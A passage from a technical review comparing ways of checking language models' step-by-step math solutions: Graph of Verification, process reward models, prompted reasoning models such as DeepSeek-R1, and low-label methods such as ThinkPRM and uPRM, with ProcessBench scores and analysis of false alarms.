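| Llama-3.3-70B | Single pass | 78.6 | 54.4 | 46.0 |
| | Eight votes | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 |
| | GoV | 78.6 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

GoV's advantage is largest on the harder problems. With the 32B model, it scores 29 points higher than a single pass on OlympiadBench. Voting accounts for only a small part of these gains, so extra calls alone don't explain them. The exception is Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, where GoV ties with a single pass and eight votes do better than both.

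In a separate run on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues reported accuracies that give GoV an F1 of 79.3 with the 32B model and 82.1 with the 72B model, both slightly above the original figures.

With Qwen2.5-72B, PARC scored lower than GoV, reaching 74.1 on GSM8K and 66.5 on MATH, although these numbers come from a public rebuttal by PARC's developers, whose code was not yet available. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods with four models, GoV had the higher F1 on GSM8K with all four. On 450 medical solutions, PARC was ahead with two of the four, so inclusive context is not always the better choice for prose. Even on mathematics, the methods differ in their prompts and procedures as well as in context, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

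### Comparison with process reward models

Fang and colleagues' main results do not include any PRMs. An appendix compares GoV on Qwen2.5-7B with four PRMs of 7B or 8B parameters and says that GoV is consistently better. It is better on MATH and OlympiadBench, but on GSM8K Skywork-PRM-7B scores 70.8 to GoV's 58.0. (The appendix also swaps the PRMs' accuracies on correct and wrong solutions, which does not affect F1.)

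The four PRMs are also fairly weak. The appendix leaves out the 7B model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on PRM800K, even though the ProcessBench paper reports its scores alongside those of the other four. It also leaves out the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025. The next table includes these, along with PURE-PRM-7B from *Stop Summation* (2025).

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
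|---|---|---|---|
| GoV, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 55.0 | 42.9 |
| GoV, Qwen2.5-32B | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| GoV, Qwen2.5-72B | 80.3 | 75.2 | 62.2 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 69.0 | 66.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 |

At 7B, the PRM trained on PRM800K's labels beats GoV by about 8 to 10 points on each part. But GoV on the 32B model beats that PRM by 10 to 15 points, so someone who can run a model that large would gain no accuracy by collecting those labels to train a 7B verifier.

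Zhang and colleagues' 7B PRM outperforms GoV even when GoV runs on a model ten times as large, by 2.1, 2.4 and 5.3 points. It also scores a solution in one run, while GoV makes a call for every paragraph. Its lead comes mostly from finding errors. On OlympiadBench the two accept nearly the same share of correct solutions, 85.5% for the PRM and 84.0% for GoV, but the PRM finds the first error in 55.7% of wrong solutions, compared with 49.4% for GoV.

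GoV's advantage is that the user can swap in a better model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the accuracies Wang and colleagues report for GoV on GSM8K give an F1 of 86.8, above the 7B PRM and almost level with the 72B one. A better model may also make it unnecessary to split the solution into blocks. In a single pass, o1-mini scored 93.2, 88.9 and 87.2 on the three parts, higher than every verifier in the table.

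### False alarms

Under GoV's rules, one rejected block is enough to reject the whole solution, so small error rates add up. Suppose the model wrongly rejects a sound block with probability a and catches a faulty one with probability d, and that its mistakes are independent. For a solution with n blocks:

chance of accepting it if it is sound = (1 − a)ⁿ

chance of finding a first error in block k = (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × d

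If the model passes 99% of sound blocks, it accepts only 90% of sound ten-block solutions. False alarms also make it worse at locating real errors, because it has to pass every sound block before the faulty one. With a false-alarm rate a of 5% and a detection rate d of 70%, it finds an error in the sixth block only 54% of the time.

Llama-3.3-70B shows the effect most clearly. On OlympiadBench, GoV raised the share of first errors the model found from 30.9% to 57.0%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 90.0% to 64.6%. Correct solutions there average 8.7 steps, so a false-alarm rate of about 5% per step would produce that acceptance rate.

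GoV raised F1 by 14.5 points but rejected more correct solutions, a trade many users would not want. Suppose a teacher has 100 solutions of this kind, 80 of them correct. A single pass would wrongly reject about 8 of the 80, and GoV would reject about 28. GoV would locate the first error in 11 of the 20 wrong solutions, compared with 6 for a single pass.

Difficulty seems to affect how often GoV accepts correct solutions more than length does. With Qwen2.5-72B, GoV accepted 98.9% of correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 84.0% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. These acceptance rates work out to false-alarm rates of about 0.2% and 2% per paragraph, respectively. At the GSM8K rate, GoV would have accepted about 98% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, even though they are longer.

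Splitting a solution into blocks does not always increase false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 46.0% of correct OlympiadBench solutions in a single pass and 74.9% with GoV. Judging a whole solution was apparently so hard for this model that asking it simpler questions reduced both false alarms and missed errors.

One remedy is to avoid letting a single failed check decide the matter. SelfCheck does this with a confidence score. If c checks contradict the solution and u are inconclusive, the score is

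w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u))

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and a second lowers it to 0.24. Miao and colleagues chose this scoring function because the checks are unreliable. The score works well for weighting votes among several answers, but it doesn't identify the first error.

Exact checks are another remedy where the task allows them. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba (2026) had a language model look for structural defects in argument graphs. The model caught nearly all the defects but also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs. Bąba recommends running deterministic checks first and using a model only for what they can't settle.

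Formal structure does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate, however. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts reasoning into a structured form and checks each step with a mixture of methods. It rejected 11.4% of correct solutions in a small test on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. GoV on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 1.1%, though the underlying model may account for some of the difference.

### Stopping at the first rejected block

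The first block a model rejects may not be where the solution went wrong. Take the earlier problem of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount:

1. The discount was 20% of £80, or £16.
2. The original price was therefore £80 + £16 = £96.
3. As a check, 20% of £96 is £16.

The first error is in step 1, since the discount applies to the original price. A model that misses this error will probably accept step 2, which follows from step 1, and then reject step 3 because 20% of £96 is £19.20. GoV would then report step 3 as the first error and get no credit.

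Wang and colleagues try to trace such errors back to their source. Their method, PRO, checks each block against what comes before it, as GoV does, and also checks whether the block properly supports the next one. If the two results conflict, it divides the passage more finely and checks again. The model then lists up to five possible sources of the error, tries repairing each, and chooses one.

On GSM8K this made little difference. PRO's F1 was about one point higher than GoV's with two of the four models and within a point with the other two. PRO helped more on the medical solutions, where errors can stay plausible for longer, with gains of 2 to 19 points. However, with all four models it accepted fewer correct medical solutions than GoV did.

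The extra checks also lowered PRO's score when it had no final stage to choose between the candidates. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-32B, a version with only the forward check scored 68.6. Adding the backward check and the finer division lowered this to 57.8, and adding the final stage raised it to 79.1.

Another approach is to let the verifier revise its judgments. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a proof into small claims and tracks how they depend on one another. In one case, the agent rejected a step, then withdrew the objection after re-examining its counterexample and finding that it didn't address the exact statement in question. The agent then verified the rest of the proof in order. GoV's rule would have ended the check at the mistaken rejection.

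## Reasoning models as verifiers: DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B against trained reward models

Reasoning models may not need block-by-block checking, judging by o1-mini's single-pass scores. But o1-mini is only one closed model, and OpenAI has disclosed little about its training. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, and tried to find out where the models' ability to judge comes from.

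Both models learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires outcome labels but no step labels.

### ProcessBench scores without step labels

The table compares DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both prompted to find the first error, with Qwen's two PRMs. It also includes two R1-Distill models, which are smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning. All scores are first-error F1.

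| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 89.3 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 84.7 | 79.5 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 60.8 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
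| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

R1 and QwQ-32B beat the 72B PRM by 2 to 3 points on grade-school problems and by 5 to 8 points on the harder ones. On Omni-MATH, QwQ-32B found more of the first errors than the PRM did (71.1% to 64.8%) and also accepted more of the correct solutions (83.8% to 78.8%), so it was not just stricter. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, averages only 49.3 with eight votes.

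At 7B, however, the distilled model scored 20 points below Qwen's PRM, so in early 2025 the PRM was still a much better choice for anyone who could only run a model of that size.

### Does learning to solve teach a model to judge?

Feng and colleagues suspected that solving problems and judging solutions are closely related skills. To test this, they had each model attempt the ProcessBench problems, then checked whether it was better at judging solutions to the problems it had solved. The percentages below come from their counts.

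| Model | Correct verdicts, problems it solved | Correct verdicts, problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% |

They used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the two skills were unrelated. R1 gave the correct verdict in 2,685 of the 3,400 cases, or 79.0%. It solved the problem in 2,612 cases, so with no relationship it should have judged about 2,063 of these correctly. The actual number was 2,138. The test does the same for all four combinations of solved or failed and judged correctly or incorrectly, and adds up the differences:

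χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For R1 this comes to about 56. If the skills were unrelated, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The relationship was significant for all four models on the whole benchmark, and in 14 of the 16 tests on its separate parts.

However, the test can't show that one skill produces the other, because some problems are harder both to solve and to judge. Harder problems also get more wrong solutions, which are scored more strictly. This probably explains much of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B, which accepts nearly all correct solutions and misses most errors. R1 correctly judged 69% of solutions to problems it had failed to solve, so a model doesn't have to be able to solve a problem to check a solution to it.

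Feng and colleagues got more direct evidence by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with no instruction training, with reinforcement learning on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on final answers. Throughout training, they measured the model's accuracy at solving problems and its ProcessBench F1.

Judging F1 and solving accuracy both improved on all four parts of the benchmark, and F1 often improved first. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply in the first 80 training steps while accuracy climbed more gradually. On OlympiadBench, F1 rose steadily while accuracy fluctuated. Both improved modestly on Omni-MATH.

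This is reasonable evidence that training on outcome labels can improve step checking, although it comes from one run with one small model. Some of the early jump in F1 may come from the model learning to give a verdict in the requested form, which base models often fail to do, rather than from better checking.

Feng and colleagues also tried giving each model its own solution as a reference while it judged, a method they call Self-REF. This helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a great deal on GSM8K, where F1 rose from 59.8 to 83.2, but hardly at all on Omni-MATH, where it went from 35.7 to 37.4. Presumably its own solutions to Olympiad problems were too often wrong to be useful. Its average rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (Feng and colleagues give the second figure as 63.9, which doesn't match their scores for the four parts.)

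The reference did not help the reasoning models. QwQ-32B's average fell by about a point and R1's by more than two. Feng and colleagues think these models had already learned what the reference would provide through reinforcement learning. A simpler possibility is that the models work out the answer themselves while thinking about the solution.

Writing out the reasoning seems to help even an ordinary model. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a judge that takes its verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's token probabilities, with no written analysis, averages about 37 on ProcessBench. The same model averages 52.2 when it writes critiques and the verdict is decided by a vote over eight of them.

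### Choosing among a reasoning model's answers

If reasoning models judge better than PRMs, a PRM may add little by ranking their answers. Feng and colleagues had R1 and QwQ-32B write up to 64 solutions to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems each, and China's 2024 national olympiad (CNMO), with 18. They then compared three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-N selection with Qwen's 72B PRM, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and a method they call Self-PRM, in which the model ranked its own solutions.

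The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly with 64 solutions per problem. The last column shows how often at least one of the 64 was right, which is the most any selection method could achieve.

| Model and test | One attempt | Majority voting | 72B PRM | Self-PRM | Any of 64 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
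| QwQ-32B, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.4 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| R1, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

The PRM tied with majority voting every time. With 8, 16 or 32 solutions, it beat majority voting in two comparisons, lost in five and tied in eleven. Qwen's 7B PRM had shown a similar weakness with a 72B generator.

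Self-PRM matched or beat majority voting at every sample size, but its advantage is small. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 5.6 on CNMO. With 64 solutions, Self-PRM's lead is four extra correct answers out of 156, two for each model. That is too few to show that having a model rank its own solutions is more accurate than majority voting.

The results on the hard problems give more reason for doubt. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 64 solutions each model labelled correct, and how many of those were actually correct. These are the totals over the problems they list.

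| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 12 | 14 |
| Solutions | 768 | 896 |
| Solutions that were right | 18 | 107 |
| Solutions the model labelled correct | 174 | 202 |
| Labelled correct and right | 6 | 37 |
| Precision | 3.4% | 18.3% |

Precision is the share of solutions labelled correct by the verifier that are correct. Feng and colleagues describe it as below 10% on difficult problems, which is true of QwQ-32B overall but not of R1. QwQ-32B labelled 55 of the 64 solutions to one CNMO problem correct, but only 2 of those 55 were.

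Low precision is partly unavoidable when right answers are so rare. QwQ-32B rejected about 78% of its 750 wrong solutions to these problems, but that still left 168 it approved. The bigger problem is that it also rejected two thirds of its right solutions. R1's rates were almost the same, and its precision was higher mostly because it had more right solutions. On that CNMO problem, 10 of the 39 solutions R1 approved were right, or 26%, while picking at random would have given 30%.

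These results are compatible with the ProcessBench scores because the tasks differ. Here each model checked its own solutions to problems it usually gets wrong, whereas the ProcessBench solutions come from weaker models. A misunderstanding that led to a wrong solution may well remain when the same model checks it.

Using other models as judges may help with this. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four open models jointly checked 1,920 solutions that a fifth model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote for AIME 2026 problems. They found fault with 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers. They also criticised about a third of those with right answers, though some of these criticisms may be valid. The problems covered the full range of AIME difficulty, so the comparison with Self-PRM is loose.

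### Whether PRMs are still needed

Feng and colleagues conclude that PRMs may not be essential for improving complex reasoning. Their results on checking solutions support the narrower claim that prompting an existing strong reasoning model finds errors in this kind of mathematics more accurately than using the best PRM in their comparison, and requires no step labels.

Using R1 or QwQ-32B as a verifier saves on step labels but not on training, since both models needed large-scale reinforcement learning. The outcome labels for that training are far easier to get, because each problem needs only one answer key however many times the model attempts it. But most of the work has moved to the reasoning model's developer, and users avoid it only because DeepSeek and Qwen released their models. It is less clear where such a model would come from in a subject with few checkable answers.

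The scores of R1 and QwQ-32B show that models rewarded only for their final answers can become good at finding errors, at least in other models' work. There had been reason to expect such training to teach bad habits, since Zheng and colleagues argued that it also reinforces wrong steps that lead to right answers.

The comparison does not show whether step labels would improve a reasoning model further. Qwen's PRMs started from older math models that did not generate long chains of reasoning, so they differ from R1 and QwQ-32B in much more than their training on step labels. A fairer test would compare one reasoning model before and after fine-tuning on step labels. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran this test when they built ThinkPRM in *Process Reward Models That Think*, and found that even a little fine-tuning helped.

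### How prompted reasoning models go wrong

Khalifa and colleagues began by prompting existing reasoning models to check solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. They found several problems:

- Changing a few words of the instructions could move F1 by 3 to 4 points.
- Many responses contained no usable verdict, sometimes because the model gave its decision in the wrong format.
- Some models solved the problem from scratch and never assessed the solution in front of them.
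- Others kept rechecking or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

A long response was a sign that the check might be wrong. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones varied widely in length, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. Some of those long checks might have reached the right verdict with a larger token budget, but the ones stuck in a loop would not have.

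A model trained to solve problems naturally tends to check a solution by solving the problem from scratch. This can reveal that the final answer is wrong, but not which step caused the error. It also can't detect a flawed method that reaches the right answer, as in the tank example.

These findings apply less to the models with the highest scores. Khalifa and colleagues tested distilled versions of R1 with 1.5B to 14B parameters, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early release that scored 71.5 on ProcessBench, 12 points below the final QwQ-32B. A model that often failed to give a verdict could not have scored 83.7, because a missing verdict earns no credit. Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out, and a change of 3 to 4 points would remove most of the 5-point lead that R1 and QwQ-32B have over the 72B PRM.

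### Newer models on ProcessBench

R1 and QwQ-32B came out in early 2025. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ProcessBench with extended thinking off and on.

| Prompted model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 |
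| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B matches Qwen's 7B PRM, so small prompted models have largely caught up since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen3-4B's 20-point gain comes entirely from thinking longer, since its weights are the same in both columns. Small PRMs have not moved clearly ahead. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained PRMs with 4B and 14B parameters that score 74.3 and 75.8, almost the same as the prompted Qwen3 models of those sizes. However, Universal-PRM-7B reaches 77.8 in Sun and colleagues' tests, slightly above Qwen3-32B.

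The top scores have hardly changed. Gemini-3.8-flash is less than a point above QwQ-32B, and none of these models reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. GPT-5.5 is much stronger than o1-mini, so its score of 80.1 probably reflects the test or the prompt more than its mathematical ability. One possible reason for the low score is that GPT-5.5 reports errors too early, which first-error F1 counts as misses. On Sun and colleagues' own test of scientific and logical reasoning, with thinking off, it reported an error before the first real one in 41.7% of faulty solutions, compared with 24.3% for Gemini-3.8-flash.

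Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, measured how much the exact position of the error matters by scoring the same ProcessBench verdicts against three criteria: naming the exact step, coming within one step of it, or only recognising that the solution contained an error. Under all three, the verifier also had to accept correct solutions. The figures are accuracies with eight votes.

| Verifier | Exact step | Within one step | Any error detected |
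|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7% | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 84.4% | 89.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.7% | 83.9% | 91.2% |

ProcessBench is close to saturated as a test of whether a solution contains an error. In about three quarters of its failures under exact scoring, gpt-oss-120b correctly rejected a faulty solution but identified the wrong step. The PRM's disadvantage also shrinks from 8 points to 5 when scoring ignores the error's position.

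On the last column, a model that only solved each problem and compared answers could score at most about 85%, because 521 of the 3,400 solutions have a right answer but a wrong step. To reach 96%, the reasoning models must have caught at least about 70% of those 521, so they check the steps too, at least when the errors are of this kind.

It isn't clear how much better a verifier could get at locating the exact step that contains an error. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels for error positions may be wrong, especially for Olympiad problems, where their annotators often disagreed. A score in the mid-80s could be near the practical limit, and a strong verifier may lose points for correct answers where the label is wrong.

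The errors in ProcessBench are also fairly easy to spot by current standards. Wu and colleagues point out that its solutions come from models that did not reason at length and tended to make elementary mistakes. Newer reasoning models make subtler mistakes, and the same verifiers do much worse on OPV-Bench, a harder test that Wu and colleagues built. Wang, Singh and colleagues left ProcessBench out of their 2026 experiments because its solutions are much shorter than the ones developers now need to check.

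## Fine-tuning with few labels or none: ThinkPRM and uPRM

How much data to label and whether to train a verifier are separate decisions. Lightman and colleagues collected the step labels in PRM800K and trained a PRM on them, but a developer can also fine-tune a verifier on a small number of step labels, on outcome labels alone, or on a signal from inside a model. Researchers tried all three in 2025 and 2026, and their results give some idea of how much a verifier gains from labels and how much from training of any kind.

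### ThinkPRM: a thousand written checks

Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM to fix the faults they found in prompted reasoning models, such as endless rechecking and missing verdicts. ThinkPRM writes an analysis of each step and marks the step correct or incorrect, whereas a conventional PRM gives each step a score without explaining it. ThinkPRM then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the whole solution is correct. The solution's score is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no".

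They made the training examples as follows:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote four checks of each solution they drew from PRM800K.
2. They compared the verdict on every step with the human label and discarded the whole check if any verdict disagreed. They also discarded checks that ran past 4,096 tokens or lacked a clear verdict on some step.
3. They stopped when they had 1,000 checks, roughly balanced between solutions with right and wrong answers, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on them.

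The human labels serve only to filter the checks, and nobody had to write an explanation of an error. The 1,000 checks cover about 8,100 step labels, or roughly 1% of the 712,000 that Khalifa and colleagues count in PRM800K. The number of labels used is somewhat higher, because filtering also required labels for the rejected checks. Training the 14B version took an hour and a half on one GPU.

They tested the models on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, but the models only had to decide whether each solution was correct as a whole, which is a looser standard than first-error F1. The table gives the results on OlympiadBench, where random guessing scores 39.1.

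| Base model | F1, prompted | F1, fine-tuned | Unusable responses, prompted | Unusable responses, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from the models giving usable verdicts more often. The 1.5B model failed to give a valid verdict on half of the solutions before fine-tuning and on almost none afterwards. QwQ-32B-Preview was the exception, with more unusable responses after fine-tuning than before. Khalifa and colleagues had trouble training it with their low-compute method.

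A better prompt also closes part of the gap. Asking the 14B model to name the first wrong step before giving its verdict raised its F1 from 72.8 to 77.7 without any training. Fine-tuning therefore adds about 10 points over the best prompt tested, compared with about 15 over the original prompt.

ThinkPRM does less well when it has to find the first error in a solution. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list a first-error F1 of 59.1 for ThinkPRM-14B across the four parts of ProcessBench, only slightly above the 56.5 for the 7B PRM trained on all of PRM800K. On OlympiadBench, ThinkPRM-14B scores 53.9 for finding the first error and 87.3 for judging the whole solution. It seems to be much better at recognising a bad solution than at finding where it went wrong, although differences in prompting could explain part of the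 gap.

ThinkPRM-14B may not beat its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on first-error F1. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the 7B and 32B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen scored 53.0 and 76.7 with only a prompt, so the 14B version would probably score between them.

### ThinkPRM against full supervision

For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained conventional PRMs from the same base models on all 712,000 labels, of which ThinkPRM had used about 1%. ThinkPRM-14B was as good as or better than its conventional counterpart at choosing among solutions to 100 MATH problems, and better on AIME 2024. The researchers also used the 1.5B versions to guide a beam search, in which the generator proposes several next steps and the verifier selects which ones to continue from. With this method, ThinkPRM led by about 5 points on MATH.

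This comparison shows that a model that reasons in writing can perform better with 8,000 labels than the same model does with 712,000 when it outputs only scores. It doesn't show that the extra labels were useless, because the two verifiers also work differently. Reasoning in writing makes each check longer, at about 1,000 tokens on average in the training examples.

ThinkPRM also beat the conventional PRM outside mathematics, even though all its training examples were mathematical. It led by 8 percentage points when choosing among 32 answers to physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and by 4.5 points on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The tests were small, with 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

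The conventional PRM's accuracy on physics fell sharply when it had 32 answers to choose from. This can happen because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that an unreliable verifier scores highly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on far more data than ThinkPRM, also did poorly on the programming problems.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned new versions of ThinkPRM on 65,000 filtered checks. These did better than the original on MATH but somewhat worse on subjects outside mathematics. The original works well on other subjects, possibly because its thousand training examples were enough to teach the model how to write a check but too few to displace much of what it already knew.

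The step labels did matter for the filtering. Khalifa and colleagues also tried keeping every check whose final verdict matched the answer key, regardless of its judgments on individual steps. This yielded 128,000 checks, nearly twice as many, but the 1.5B verifier trained on them was clearly worse at guiding a search. A check can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning, which the verifier then learns to imitate.

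Thinking for longer helped ThinkPRM more than it helped a prompted model. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions from ProcessBench, Khalifa and colleagues repeatedly told both to check their work again. The prompted model got worse after 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM ended up 15 points ahead of the conventional 14B PRM, which can't use extra thinking time. But ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to rank the solutions it scores highly.

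Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a similar verifier on 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems. It reasons about each step and also writes and runs Python code to test it. No person labelled any steps, but the automatic labels took a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and ran 32 to 128 continuations from each step. They labelled a step good if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. They then discarded the 51% of candidate solutions in which any of these labels differed from a model judge's.

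GenPRM-32B has a first-error F1 of 77.6 in Fan and colleagues' table. Its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reached 76.7 in Feng and colleagues' tests with only a prompt. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that at this size GenPRM's extensive labelling improved a single check very little.

### uPRM: training on a model's own probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, published in May 2026, describes a method that uses no step labels or answer keys. It relies on the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. The method gives Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a solution with a "+" or "−" after each step and reads the probability the model assigns to each mark. It treats a set of marks with high probability as a good set of labels.

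If the first error is in step j, the marks should be "+" for every step before j and "−" for step j itself. The score for that position is

S(j) = log pⱼ⁻ + Σₜ₍ₜ<ⱼ₎ log pₜ⁺

where pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks after step t, scaled to add up to 1. If the solution has no error, the score is the sum of log pₜ⁺ over all the steps.

In the tank solution from earlier, step 2 strikes out the 6s. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after step 1, 0.40 after step 2 and, if step 2 has a "+", 0.80 after step 3.

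| First error | Marks | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | −0.56 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.076 | −2.58 |
| None | + + + | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.304 | −1.19 |

Step 2 has the highest score, so it is the best guess. Picking the highest-scoring step is already a prompted verifier, which uPRM's developers use as their baseline.

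uPRM improves on the baseline by scoring several solutions together. The developers join about 13 marked solutions into one long text, so that the model sees the earlier ones, marks included, when it assigns probabilities to the later ones. The earlier solutions then act as worked examples. If their marks are sensible, the right marks on later solutions become easier to predict, and the whole set gets a higher score.

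But consistency alone can also produce a high score. If every solution in the text has "+" after every step, the model soon predicts another "+", whether or not the next step is right. The same happens if every solution has its first error in step 1. The developers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the solutions in a batch fall into these two groups. The penalty relies on a mild assumption about the data and might need adjusting for a set of solutions that are nearly all correct.

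Thirteen solutions with six steps each have 7¹³, or about 97 billion, combinations of error positions, which is too many to try them all, so the developers train a PRM to propose the positions. It starts as a copy of the same 14B model with a small number of added weights. Reinforcement learning makes proposals with high joint scores more likely, and an extra term in the objective stops the PRM from becoming too certain too early. When that term was too small, joint scores rose fastest but the PRM's predictions collapsed into near-certainty, so a high joint score doesn't guarantee a good verifier.

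The finished PRM no longer needs the other solutions. It scores each one separately in a single pass, like any other PRM.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, F1 | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM, F1 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| First errors uPRM found | 44% | 41% | 35% | 34% |
| Correct solutions uPRM accepted | 89% | 72% | 55% | 48% |

Training without labels added 8 to 13 points of first-error F1 and improved both error detection and acceptance of correct solutions on every part. But uPRM is still not very accurate. It wrongly flags an error in more than half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions.

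The baseline is also weak. Having the same 14B model write critiques and vote gives an average of 52.2 with no training, compared with 48.4 for uPRM. Fang and colleagues report that Graph of Verification scores 72.9 on GSM8K with this model, 15 points above uPRM, but it uses many more model calls. uPRM is therefore most useful for scoring many solutions quickly.

It is harder to tell how much accuracy uPRM loses by training without labels, because the uPRM paper gives no ProcessBench score for its supervised version, which was trained from the same model on the same PRM800K solutions but with the human labels. The 7B PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averages 56.5 on ProcessBench, about 8 points more than uPRM, despite being half the size.

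uPRM may also owe something to human labels indirectly. It uses only the text of the PRM800K solutions, but Lightman and colleagues had chosen many of those with the help of human labels. A random collection of solutions might teach it less.

### TIPS: learning to check steps from final answers

Outcome labels are a middle option, since many problems come with an answer key. Fan and colleagues use them in TIPS, where a reasoning model reads and thinks about a solution, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only the prediction about the final answer, with 1 if it agrees with the key and 0 if it doesn't.

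The model checks each solution several times, and training adjusts the probability of every token in a check according to that check's reward minus the group's average. If six of eight checks reach the right verdict, those six get +0.25 and the other two get −0.75. Training also reinforces the step marks in a successful check, even though the reward doesn't depend on their accuracy.

Fan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect the marks to improve anyway. In simplified notation,

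information about the steps ≥ H(D) − H(e) − H(D | steps)

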